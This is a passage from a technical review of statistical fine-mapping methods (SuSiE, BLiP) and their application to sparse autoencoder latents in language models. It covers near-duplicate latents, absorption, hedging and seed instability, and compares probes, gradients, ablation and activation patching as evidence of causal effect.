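Spector and Janson simulated linear regressions with correlated variables, usually 1,000 of them, and set q to 0.1. They measured power with the same weights that BLiP maximises. With ten effects, SuSiE nearly matched BLiP applied to samples from a full Bayesian model. With more effects, SuSiE had far less power and exceeded the limit on false discoveries, because its approximation becomes less accurate as the number of effects grows. Applying BLiP to SuSiE's posterior increased power in every setting and often reduced false discoveries.

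Sampling was sometimes faster than SuSiE. With 10,000 variables and 500 effects, the sampler took two hours, SuSiE took nine, and BLiP added a few minutes.

They also tested yes-or-no outcomes, which they created by recording only whether a continuous outcome was above zero. BLiP was most powerful when it used samples from a probit model, which is designed for such data, and it often outperformed linear methods by a wide margin. The probit sampler was about ten times slower than the linear one. Changing the likelihood didn't require a new version of IBSS, because BLiP uses whatever samples the model produces.

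Spector and Janson tested BLiP on other researchers' SuSiE fits for height, cardiovascular disease and two kinds of cholesterol in about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank. BLiP took less than a minute per trait and increased the number of discoveries by 15–20%, or by 30–50% when weighted by group size. The gain does not depend on the weights, because BLiP also found more groups at or below any given size. Other studies in a public catalogue corroborated 45–65% of the new discoveries, about the same rate as for the original ones. But the catalogue records associations, so a match is better evidence that a region holds a signal than that the group contains its cause.

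BLiP's error limit holds only if the probabilities it receives are correct. When variables are nearly identical, a sampler can settle on one copy and rarely visit the other. Spector and Janson recommend pooling several runs from random starting points, which tends to spread the probability over the copies and so overstate the uncertainty about location. They also suggest replacing p_G in the error limit with a cautious lower bound. In simulations with the real genotypes, SuSiE followed by BLiP stayed within the limit. However, Cui and colleagues found that SuSiE's high inclusion probabilities were badly overconfident for real traits in the same biobank, and BLiP cannot detect an overconfident posterior.

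## How near-duplicate features arise inside a network

All these methods take the columns of the regression as given. Inheritance makes the columns similar for genetic variants, and training makes them similar for the latents of an SAE. Training can give two latents similar activations, similar decoder directions, or both.

### Similar activations and similar directions

Correlation measures how similar two latents' activations are, and the usual measure of how similar their directions are is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Genetic variants have columns of counts, which can be correlated as activations can, but they have no directions to compare.

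Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction (a cosine of 1), but one is active on even numbers and the other on odd numbers. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the correlation between their activations is about −0.01, and a regression can easily separate them. If contracts are the only texts in formal language in a set of recorded prompts, the activations of a latent for contracts and a latent for formal language can have a correlation of 1, even if their decoder directions are at right angles. No regression on these prompts can separate them, though ablating each in turn might.

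*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that two latents can have similar directions without being active on similar inputs, or the reverse, even in an SAE that reconstructs the network's activations perfectly. In practice, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents with closer directions tend to be active on the same inputs, although the link was weaker in a model's first layer than in a later one. The link also depends on how the SAE works. The SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. These SAEs can contain closely aligned directions as long as the latents are not active on the same input.

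### How common near-duplicates are

Nobody appears to have published a count of the latent pairs whose activations correlate above 0.9 or 0.99 for any language model. Counting them is not difficult. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) treats latents correlated above 0.95 as redundant and uses their number to compare SAEs.

The nearest figures come from image models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged latents in a tree and measured how much each one overlapped with its closest sibling. The measure was the number of inputs on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. This ratio exceeded 0.5 for about 1,700 latents in an SAE for CLIP and about 700 in one for DINO. For two equally common, rarely active latents, a ratio of 0.5 means each is active on two thirds of the other's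 inputs, so their on-off patterns correlate at about 0.67. Such a pair is easy to separate by the standards of fine-mapping.

There is also a reason to expect fewer near-duplicates in an SAE than in a stretch of DNA. Suppose two latents always have the same activation z, with directions d₁ and d₂. A single latent with direction d₁ + d₂ would give the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so a limit on the number of active latents favours merging them. Many SAEs instead penalize the sum of the activations, as in the lasso. If all directions must have length 1, the penalty is 2z for the pair and z times the length of d₁ + d₂ for the merged latent, which is smaller unless d₁ and d₂ are identical. If they are identical, the penalties are equal, and the SAE may keep both copies.

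This argument applies to activations over the whole training set. Someone who studies a single behaviour usually uses a much narrower set of prompts, where latents may coincide far more often, as in the contracts example. Published counts for general text would therefore not be enough to determine how many near-duplicates a particular study contains.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how close the latents' directions were to one another in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Few latents had a close neighbour, but in some SAEs between 10 and 100 had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE they investigated further, each of these neighbours was dead, meaning it was never active in over 250 million word fragments. A dead latent is a column of zeros in a regression, so it cannot substitute for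 any other variable. In an SAE for an older image model, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents had a very close neighbour. Michaud and colleagues suggest that some of these may be true duplicates, since that SAE had the lasso-type penalty.

### Matching directions that are never active

Researchers often test an SAE by checking whether it has a latent whose direction is close to that of a known feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether such latents are active when the feature is present. The test used a small artificial network that stores features in eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs for it, a good one that allowed four active latents per input and a deliberately degraded one that allowed 13. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the closest direction and presented the feature alone 500 times. Bal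 called the match causally inert if the latent was never active, because ablating it could not change anything.

Bal reports that, among latents matching a true direction with a cosine of at least 0.90, up to 77% were inert in the degraded SAE and 9% in the good one. The 9% is correct (two of 22), but the 77% is 17 of all 22 closest matches, regardless of cosine. Most of those 22 cannot have reached 0.90, because only about 11% of the features had a match that close in the degraded SAE. When Bal retrained both SAEs and counted only matches above 0.90, three of 18 (17%) were inert in the degraded SAE and again two of 22 in the good one.

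All five inert matches have the same explanation. The network had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis, which causes little confusion if they rarely occur together. The SAE learned one latent for the axis, and because a latent's activation cannot be negative, it was active for only one of the two features. Bal's matching assigned the latent to both because it ignored the sign of the cosine, which would have exposed all five cases. One such latent was active in every trial of one feature and in no trial of the opposite one, despite a cosine of −0.9997. Setting it to a negative value still raised the opposite feature in the output, so the match was inert under ablation but not under steering.

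Bal also tested an SAE for the language model GPT-2 on 83 concepts, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert. Even so, anyone who selects candidate latents by direction should check that they are active on the relevant inputs. A regression on activations does this automatically.

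### Splitting

A larger SAE can represent more concepts, but it can also divide one concept among several latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two small SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Many latents in the larger SAE closely matched a latent in the smaller one, but 657 had no close match.

Splitting a concept across several latents can lower an SAE's training loss if the concept varies continuously, like the day of the year. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, and the loss fell steadily as they added latents, because each latent could specialise in a shorter arc. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. In a simulation where a single common feature behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only three million features,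 because most of the latents went to the common one. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the SAEs used no more than about two latents per dimension. It is not yet known whether large SAEs waste latents in this way.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how widely SAEs spread concepts across latents. They generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained simple classifiers to recognise these from a limited number of latents. The classifiers kept improving until they had at least ten latents. Some of these latents may represent different parts of a broad concept such as "science" rather than duplicate one another.

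Splitting can create latents that share a direction but cannot replace one another. Suppose an SAE divides a concept among nine latents, each active on a different ninth of the concept's inputs. The cosine between any two latents' directions is 1, but their activations hardly correlate. If the output depends on the concept, all nine are effect variables. Each has a ninth of the original variance, so a concept with an expected z-score of 12 becomes nine latents with z-scores of about 4. SuSiE should return nine separate credible sets, using nine of the ten effects that the software allows by default.

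### Absorption and hedging

Absorption occurs when one concept is a special case of another. Suppose an SAE has one latent for American cities and another for New York. Both should be active on a sentence about New York, but the SAE is trained to keep few latents active. It can use one fewer by adding the "American city" direction to the New York latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that sentence. The general latent then appears to represent American cities but is inactive for some of them.

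Absorption makes the two latents' directions more similar and their activations less correlated. Suppose 1% of inputs mention an American city, a fifth of those inputs mention New York, and the two concepts have directions at right angles. Without absorption, the latents' activations have a correlation of 0.45 and their directions have a cosine of 0. With full absorption, the correlation falls to about 0. The New York latent's direction becomes the sum of the two concept directions, and its cosine with the general direction is 0.71 if both parts are equally strong. If the output depends only on whether the text mentions an American city, absorption also turns one effect variable into two.

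In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a symptom of absorption. They collected texts on which a latent was active, had a language model write similar ones, and recorded how often the latent was active on the new texts. They examined 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, from an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, and found that 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not fully explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples.

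Across seven SAE designs, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs grew. Absorption would produce this decline, because a larger SAE has more specific latents to absorb the general ones. But a latent can miss relevant texts for other reasons, so the figures don't measure absorption alone.

Hedging is the opposite problem and occurs when an SAE is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that if two concepts are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent absorbs part of the other concept's direction. The cause is the squared reconstruction error. Suppose concept B occurs only together with concept A, in 20% of A's appearances, and that their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE has one latent, which adds the same vector whenever A is present. If it adds only A's direction, it misses B in 20% of cases, for an average squared error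 of 0.2. If it also adds 0.2 times B's direction, it is slightly wrong every time, but the average falls to

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these proportions, the latent's cosine similarity with B was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with A. The latent did not include B when the concepts were independent, and it included a negative component of B when they were negatively correlated.

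One experiment measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training, with an unenlarged copy for comparison. If hedging had mixed parts of concepts that lacked their own latent into the old latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new latents. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents. The shift was by far the largest at 4,096 latents or fewer. Since a larger SAE has less hedging but more absorption, changing the size cannot remove both.

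For variable selection, hedging resembles a causal variant missing from the data. If B drives the output, the latent for A can receive all the probability in B's place. The credible set will then look normal, although none of its latents cleanly represents the cause.

### The prior weight of a split concept

SuSiE usually gives every latent the same prior, so the number of latents the SAE happened to learn for a concept determines that concept's prior. A concept with nine latents gets nine times the prior weight of a concept with one.

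This has the largest effect when the latents overlap so much that the data barely separate them. Suppose nine latents represent one concept and have nearly the same activations, while a tenth represents a different concept and has a Bayes factor 20 times that of each of the others. With equal priors, the probability that the tenth is the effect variable is 20/(20 + 9) = 0.69.

The correction is to divide the prior equally among concepts first, and then among the latents of each concept:

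πⱼ = 1/(G × mⱼ)

Here G is the number of concepts and mⱼ is the number of latents that share latent j's concept. In the example, each of the nine latents gets a prior of 1/18 and the tenth gets 1/2.

| Prior | α of each of the nine latents | Total α of the split concept | α of the tenth latent | Size of the 95% credible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each latent | 0.034 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 9 |
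| Equal for each concept | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

The same data can support either a confident choice or a list of nine candidates, depending on the prior. SuSiE accepts any prior probabilities, so the correction requires no change to the algorithm. Deciding which latents belong together is difficult. Similar directions can suggest a group, but the analyst still has to choose a cut-off, and if the nine latents represent nine different concepts, the corrected prior gives each of them too little weight. Running the analysis with both priors shows whether the choice of prior changes the result. The correction doesn't help distinguish latents within a group, since they all receive the same prior.

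### Latents that change with the seed

Grouping assumes that the latents are meaningful units. Researchers can test this by training several SAEs on the same data with different random seeds, which determine each SAE's starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs for a small language model and found that about 35% of the latents appeared in only one.

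Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as present in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they appeared in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after longer training on ten billion word fragments. In other models, layers and dictionary sizes, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% to 47%.

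An individual unstable latent matters less than a stable one. Unstable latents tend to respond to surface patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor", and are active less than half as often as stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. This result is an average over randomly chosen latents, so an unstable latent could still be important for a particular behaviour.

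Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in other SAEs, but as a group they occupy similar subspaces in different SAEs. A subspace is the set of all directions that a group of directions can produce in combination, such as the plane produced by two directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accurately described the unstable latents of other SAEs.

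They reproduced this in artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, yet the SAEs agreed on the plane far more than expected by chance. The experiment shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but not that shared subspaces explain all the unstable latents in real models.

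A set of latents can be the wrong form for the answer when different SAEs represent the same plane with different directions. Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles, and the output depends only on the direction halfway between them. Both latents are then effect variables, each with an effect of 0.71 per unit of activation. An SAE trained with another seed may have directions turned by 45 degrees, so that one latent has an effect of 1 and the other has none. A perfect analysis would yield two effects for the first SAE and one for the second, although the network, the plane and the direction within it that affects the output are all unchanged.

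Putting the latents of both SAEs into one regression does not solve this. If the directions differ by, say, 20 degrees, both latents of each SAE have an effect, and one SAE's pair can replace the other's only as a whole. As in the earlier example with x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, SuSiE then tends to select one pair and report it with unwarranted confidence.

A subspace is only useful as an answer if it is small. The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, in a layer with 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Narrowing a cause to 450 dimensions rules out little, so an analyst would need to find a much smaller subspace for the behaviour in question. For latents that reappear in nearly every SAE, a credible set of latents is still a sensible answer.

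## What activations show and what only an intervention shows

A credible set computed from recorded activations lists the latents that could account for the output. Someone who plans to ablate one of them also needs to know how the output would change. Geneticists often treat regression results as evidence about what an intervention would do, but their reasons for doing so apply only partly to neural networks.

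### Why regression can reveal causes in genetics

People inherit their DNA at conception, before they develop any trait, so a disease cannot cause the inherited variants associated with it. A child also receives one of each parent's two versions of a DNA segment at random, so inheritance within a family resembles a randomised experiment.

Comparisons across a whole population are more easily confounded, because groups with different ancestry can differ in both their variants and their environments. Geneticists adjust for this by adding measures of ancestry to the regression or using a mixed model, which accounts for how closely people are related. Correlated variants nearby on the chromosome can also confound the comparison, but fine-mapping includes them as variables. If every causal variant is in the data, the adjustments work and the effects are additive, then a non-zero coefficient means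 that changing the variant would change the trait.

### Which parts carry over to a network

When a network makes a single prediction, its layers run in a fixed order, so the output cannot affect the activations that produced it. In a longer answer, however, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so earlier output can affect later activations. For example, a latent for apologetic language may be active halfway through a refusal because the refusal has already begun. Recording activations before the answer starts avoids this problem.

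Confounding is in principle easier to remove in a neural network than in genetics, where no human dataset captures everything that affects a trait. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, consider copying a layer's complete state, at every position in the text, from a run on one prompt into a run on another of the same length. They prove that this changes the output exactly as much as switching the prompt would. The complete state of one layer therefore contains everything about the prompt that can still affect the output.

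A regression on latents uses much less than the complete state, because an SAE reconstructs the state imperfectly and researchers often record latents only at the last position. Whatever is left out can confound the regression, since the prompt determines both the recorded and the unrecorded parts. Networks also have no equivalent of recombination, which gradually separates neighbouring variants, so two latents may be active together on every text that anyone could write.

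Combining latents from several layers in one regression creates another problem, because earlier latents can cause later ones. Suppose a latent in layer 5 affects the output only by activating a latent in layer 10. A regression that includes both, with enough data to separate them, gives the layer 5 latent a coefficient of zero. Yet ablating it would also deactivate the layer 10 latent and change the output. The coefficient measures only the part of an effect that does not pass through the other variables in the regression. Fine-mapping does not have this problem because genetic variants do not cause one another, and a regression on latents from a single layer avoids it too.

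### Two copies, only one of them connected

Even within one layer, recordings can leave the effect of an edit completely open. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example with two activations that are always equal, where the later layers read only the second:

H = (X, X) and F(x₁, x₂) = x₂

H is the pair of activations and F is the output. Editing x₁ does not change the output. However, a probe, meaning a regression of the output on a recorded quantity, gives a slope of 1 for x₁, which wrongly implies that raising x₁ by one unit would raise the output by one unit.

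SuSiE would give each copy an inclusion probability of 0.5, as it would for any two exact duplicates. The gradient of F is (0, 1), so a single backward pass shows that the output responds to x₂ and not to x₁. Geneticists cannot use this method because they cannot differentiate a person's height with respect to a variant.

Guo and colleagues generalise the example. Recordings reveal F only at the activations that prompts produce, so F can be altered elsewhere without any visible difference. In the example, every function of the form

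F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

gives the same output whenever x₁ = x₂. But adding 1 to x₁ changes the output by t, which can be any number. Only copy 2 matters if t = 0 and only copy 1 if t = 1, while at t = −3 raising x₁ lowers the output.

In general, let V be the span of the directions in which the recorded activations vary. Take any vector ζ at right angles to V and any recorded activation x*. Adding ζ·(x − x*) to F leaves every recorded output unchanged but changes the first-order effect of an edit by ū·ζ, where ū is the average edit. Unless ū lies in V, the recordings are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Correlations, significance tests, probe coefficients and anything else computed from the recordings alone therefore can't determine the effect.

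The proof allows F to be altered by any linear function, but stronger assumptions can rule out some alternatives. For example, SuSiE's assumption that there are few effects favours t = 0 and t = 1 over t = 0.5, which requires two effects, but gives no reason to choose t = 0 over t = 1.

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V. The figure is this high partly because they analysed small groups of prompts separately. No group had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the activations had thousands. More prompts would enlarge V but would not separate exact copies.

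### Three reasons why a probe can be wrong

To find out why a probe misjudges an edit, Guo and colleagues compare two predictions. The probe-implied change, ρ, is the probe's slope multiplied by the average amount by which the edit changes the recorded quantity. The intervention attribution, α, is the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient:

α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

Here Δ(H) is the edit, which may differ between prompts, and E denotes the average. They prove that the gap between the two predictions always splits into three terms:

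ρ − α = s + c − e

Each term has a simple example in which it accounts for the whole gap:

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, s = −2 | x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term, c = 1 | x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance, e = −0.5 | x is 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

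The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activations. In the x³ example, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The omitted-variable term arises because quantities that rise together in the recordings may not change together in an edit. The covariance term appears when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together across prompts. This can happen in ablation, which makes a larger edit where the latent is more active, but not in steering by a fixed amount.

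The last example also shows a limit of gradients, which describe the response to a small edit, whereas ablation is often a large one. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 1 in half of the cases and leaves it unchanged in the other half, so the average change is −0.5. The probe predicts this exactly, while the gradient gives an estimate twice as large.

### Testing both predictions on language models

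Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, finding antonyms, copying patterns from the prompt and doing simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. Each probe compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise it would mostly have measured differences between answers.

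The table's first results column shows results for steering with latents selected by an importance score. The other columns show results for ablating such latents one at a time. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Attribution relative to probe coefficient (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
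|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's success rates of 17% to 35% count a prediction of zero as a miss, so they can't be compared directly with the rate expected from guessing. The probe read only the last position, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there. When Guo and colleagues gave the probes averages over all positions, these zero predictions almost disappeared. The probes still predicted the wrong sign for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average, and greatly overstated the effects.

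Sampling noise does not explain the overall gap either. If the probe coefficients differed from the attributions only because of noise, the median ratio in the first results column would have been between 7% and 23%. In every model, all 20,000 simulations that assumed only noise gave a higher ratio than the real data. The evidence is weaker for individual latents, since the gap was statistically significant for only 227 of 756.

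Guo and colleagues also steered with the latents that had the largest probe coefficients. For small steps, the gradient predicted the right sign in all 380 cases, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient was almost certain to do well here because it is defined by the response to small steps, so larger steps are a harder test. When the step equalled a latent's maximum activation, the gradient was off by more than half of its own value for 4% to 24% of the latents chosen by the importance score. When the step was five times as large, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of them.

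The choice of method also affects which latents a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents by attribution or by probe coefficient, then ablated them on prompts that had not been used to choose them. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output by 0.3 to 2.2 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, while ablating those chosen by probe coefficient changed it by less than 0.03. Attribution's advantage over the importance score was smaller and statistically uncertain.

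None of these tests used SuSiE. The probes used one latent at a time, as each step of a single-effect regression does, but SuSiE also accounts for the other latents in the data. Its errors might therefore have been smaller where the omitted variables were other recorded latents. It could not have corrected for unrecorded positions or for directions in which the activations never varied.

Regression weights did contain some causal information in a study by Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a lasso-type classifier to recognise positive film reviews from 32,768 GPT-2 latents, then steered with 116 of these latents and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards "wonderful" and away from "awful". The classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects but did not reliably predict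 their size. Fitting all the latents together may have helped, because each weight then accounts for the other latents.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also applied standard attribution methods, including gradients, to a small neural network trained for the same classification. The results largely agreed with one another but not with the measured effects, and no method reliably predicted the direction of steering. A gradient is informative about an edit only if it comes from the network being edited. Xie and Al-Moubayed took their gradients from the classifier, whereas Guo and colleagues differentiated the language model itself.

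An average effect can also hide large differences between prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same latents in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and measured how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few latents changed these scores in a consistent direction. Latents linked to copying or to following rules in the prompt had especially scattered effects, as one would expect if the affected word depends on what the model is copying. Whether such a latent affects the output has a clear answer only when the prompts and the output are specified.

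### Edits that no ordinary input produces

Researchers usually justify ablation by arguing that it isolates one latent's contribution. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that any difference in the output must come from removing that latent, because ablation changes nothing else in the network. They used ablation to check predictions based on the network's weights alone. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing a latent whose direction pointed towards a group of related words changed the predicted word's score more than removing a control latent did.

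The opposing argument is that ablation may put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. In the example with two copies, x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input, and the later layers may rely on this. Any edit to one copy alone makes them unequal. According to *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, most conceivable interventions give a network internal values that no input would produce.

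A small change to the example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the output is

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 5 × max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)

On ordinary inputs the copies are equal, the second term is zero, and the gradient is still (0, 1). But if both copies have the value 2 and someone ablates x₁, the second term rises to 7.5 and the output from 2 to 9.5. The ablation makes x₁ look very important, although the second term contributes nothing on any ordinary input.

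Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a route a hidden pathway in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to B's activations. The network then classifies all the edited inputs as A, as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. The intended output therefore does not show that the edit acted through the usual mechanism.

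Grant and colleagues found that three common techniques all moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding an average difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and exchanging learned directions between prompts. They do not consider every such shift harmful, because an edit that later layers do not use, like the one to x₁ in the original example, cannot affect the output. But some edits appear harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. The researchers recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations and testing it in several contexts. They also trained a method to keep edited activations close to natural ones, but stress that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways.

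How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who plans to ablate x₁ in a deployed model needs to know about the jump from 2 to 9.5, because it would happen there too. But the jump is not a good reason to call x₁ important when explaining ordinary behaviour. The gradient is safer for that purpose because it stays at natural activations and does not trigger the extra term. However, it still describes the effect of changing one copy without the other, which never happens in ordinary use. Both copies change together, and the output changes by the same amount whichever copy the later layers read.

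### Does a successful patch reveal the mechanism?

Researchers have argued about a related problem in activation patching, which copies part of a network's state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying the part along a certain direction can make the output match the first prompt even when the network does not store the relevant information in that direction.

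Their example is a linear network with an input x and three hidden units, H₁ = x, H₂ = 0 and H₃ = x. The output is 2H₂ + H₃, so it equals x. H₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. H₂ could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it never varies. H₃ carries the signal. The table shows the result of patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Part copied | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
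|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole state | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction of H₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction of H₁ + H₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Direction of H₁ − H₂ | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Direction with the largest effect | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 9.3 |

Copying along H₁ + H₂ works perfectly, although neither unit transmits the signal in an ordinary run. H₁ differs between the inputs, and because the direction also includes H₂, the patch writes half of that difference into H₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They reported cases in GPT-2 and argued that such directions are common in MLP layers. They also found a direction that did appear to carry the information, and further experiments on the mechanism supported this finding.

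Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations. They mainly criticise the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the patch still works. When this test is applied to H₃, the one unit that carries the signal, the shortened patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

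They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In one task, patching the supposedly illusory directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had used a measure that also counts partial shifts towards the intended answer. Geiger, one of these critics, later co-authored the conference version with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

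The criticism of the test is convincing, but the original example is still valid. A patch along H₁ + H₂ produces the right output through a unit that does nothing in ordinary runs. A successful patch is therefore not enough to show that the network normally uses the patched direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each patch with a patch of the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. In the table, H₃ and H₁ + H₂ each raise the output by 4 and H₁ − H₂ lowers it by 4, for a whole-state effect of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have an opposite effect. The direction in the table's last row, for example, has about twice the effect of the whole state.

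Methods that learn a direction by rewarding large effects tend to find such cases. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such standard method found a direction, just before the output, that had three times the effect of the whole state on the model's judgement of film reviews. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. Their comparison with the whole state does not detect every misleading patch, since H₁ + H₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

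Picking the latents with the largest effects from a pool of thousands selects for large changes in the output, even though SAE training does not. Comparing those effects with the effect of a whole-state patch at the same site helps in judging whether they are plausible.

### Nearly parallel directions

Gradients separate latents easily when their decoder directions differ, but not when the directions are almost the same. Let d₁ and d₂ be two directions of length 1 with cosine c, and let g be the average gradient. Steering one unit along d₁ or d₂ has a first-order effect of d₁·g or d₂·g, and these effects can differ by at most

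|d₁·g − d₂·g| ≤ ‖d₁ − d₂‖ × ‖g‖ = √(2(1 − c)) × ‖g‖

At a cosine of 0.99, the two edits differ by a vector of length 0.14, so their effects differ by at most 0.14‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. At a cosine of 0.999, the limit is 0.045‖g‖. If steering along d₁ has an effect of 0.5‖g‖, steering along a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to d₁ must have an effect between 0.36‖g‖ and 0.64‖g‖. Choosing which of these latents to steer would then make little practical difference.

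The limit is less informative when the effects are small. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's internal state, a randomly chosen direction typically has an effect of only about 0.02‖g‖. Two nearly parallel directions could have effects of opposite signs, such as 0.05‖g‖ and −0.05‖g‖, without violating the limit.

The limit also applies only to edits of the same size on the same prompts. Two parallel latents that are active on different inputs, like the earlier pair for even and odd numbers, can have very different ablation effects. If two latents have identical recorded activations but different directions, like the pair for contracts and formal language, the gradient can separate them when a regression can't. If both the activations and the directions are identical, neither approach can separate the latents, and ablating either one has exactly the same effect.

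## Where the regression assumptions fail in a neural network

SuSiE's probabilities are correct if the outcome is a sum of a few variables, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, plus normally distributed noise that is independent across observations. Recordings from a neural network can violate all of these assumptions. Some violations distort only the probabilities within a credible set, which still contains a latent that has an effect, but others can lead SuSiE to assign a probability near 1 to a latent that has no effect.

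### Duplicates that all have an effect

SuSiE assumes that each single effect comes entirely from one variable. This suits genetics, where most close correlates of a causal variant have no effect themselves. In a neural network, however, ordinary training tends to give every copy of a feature an effect.

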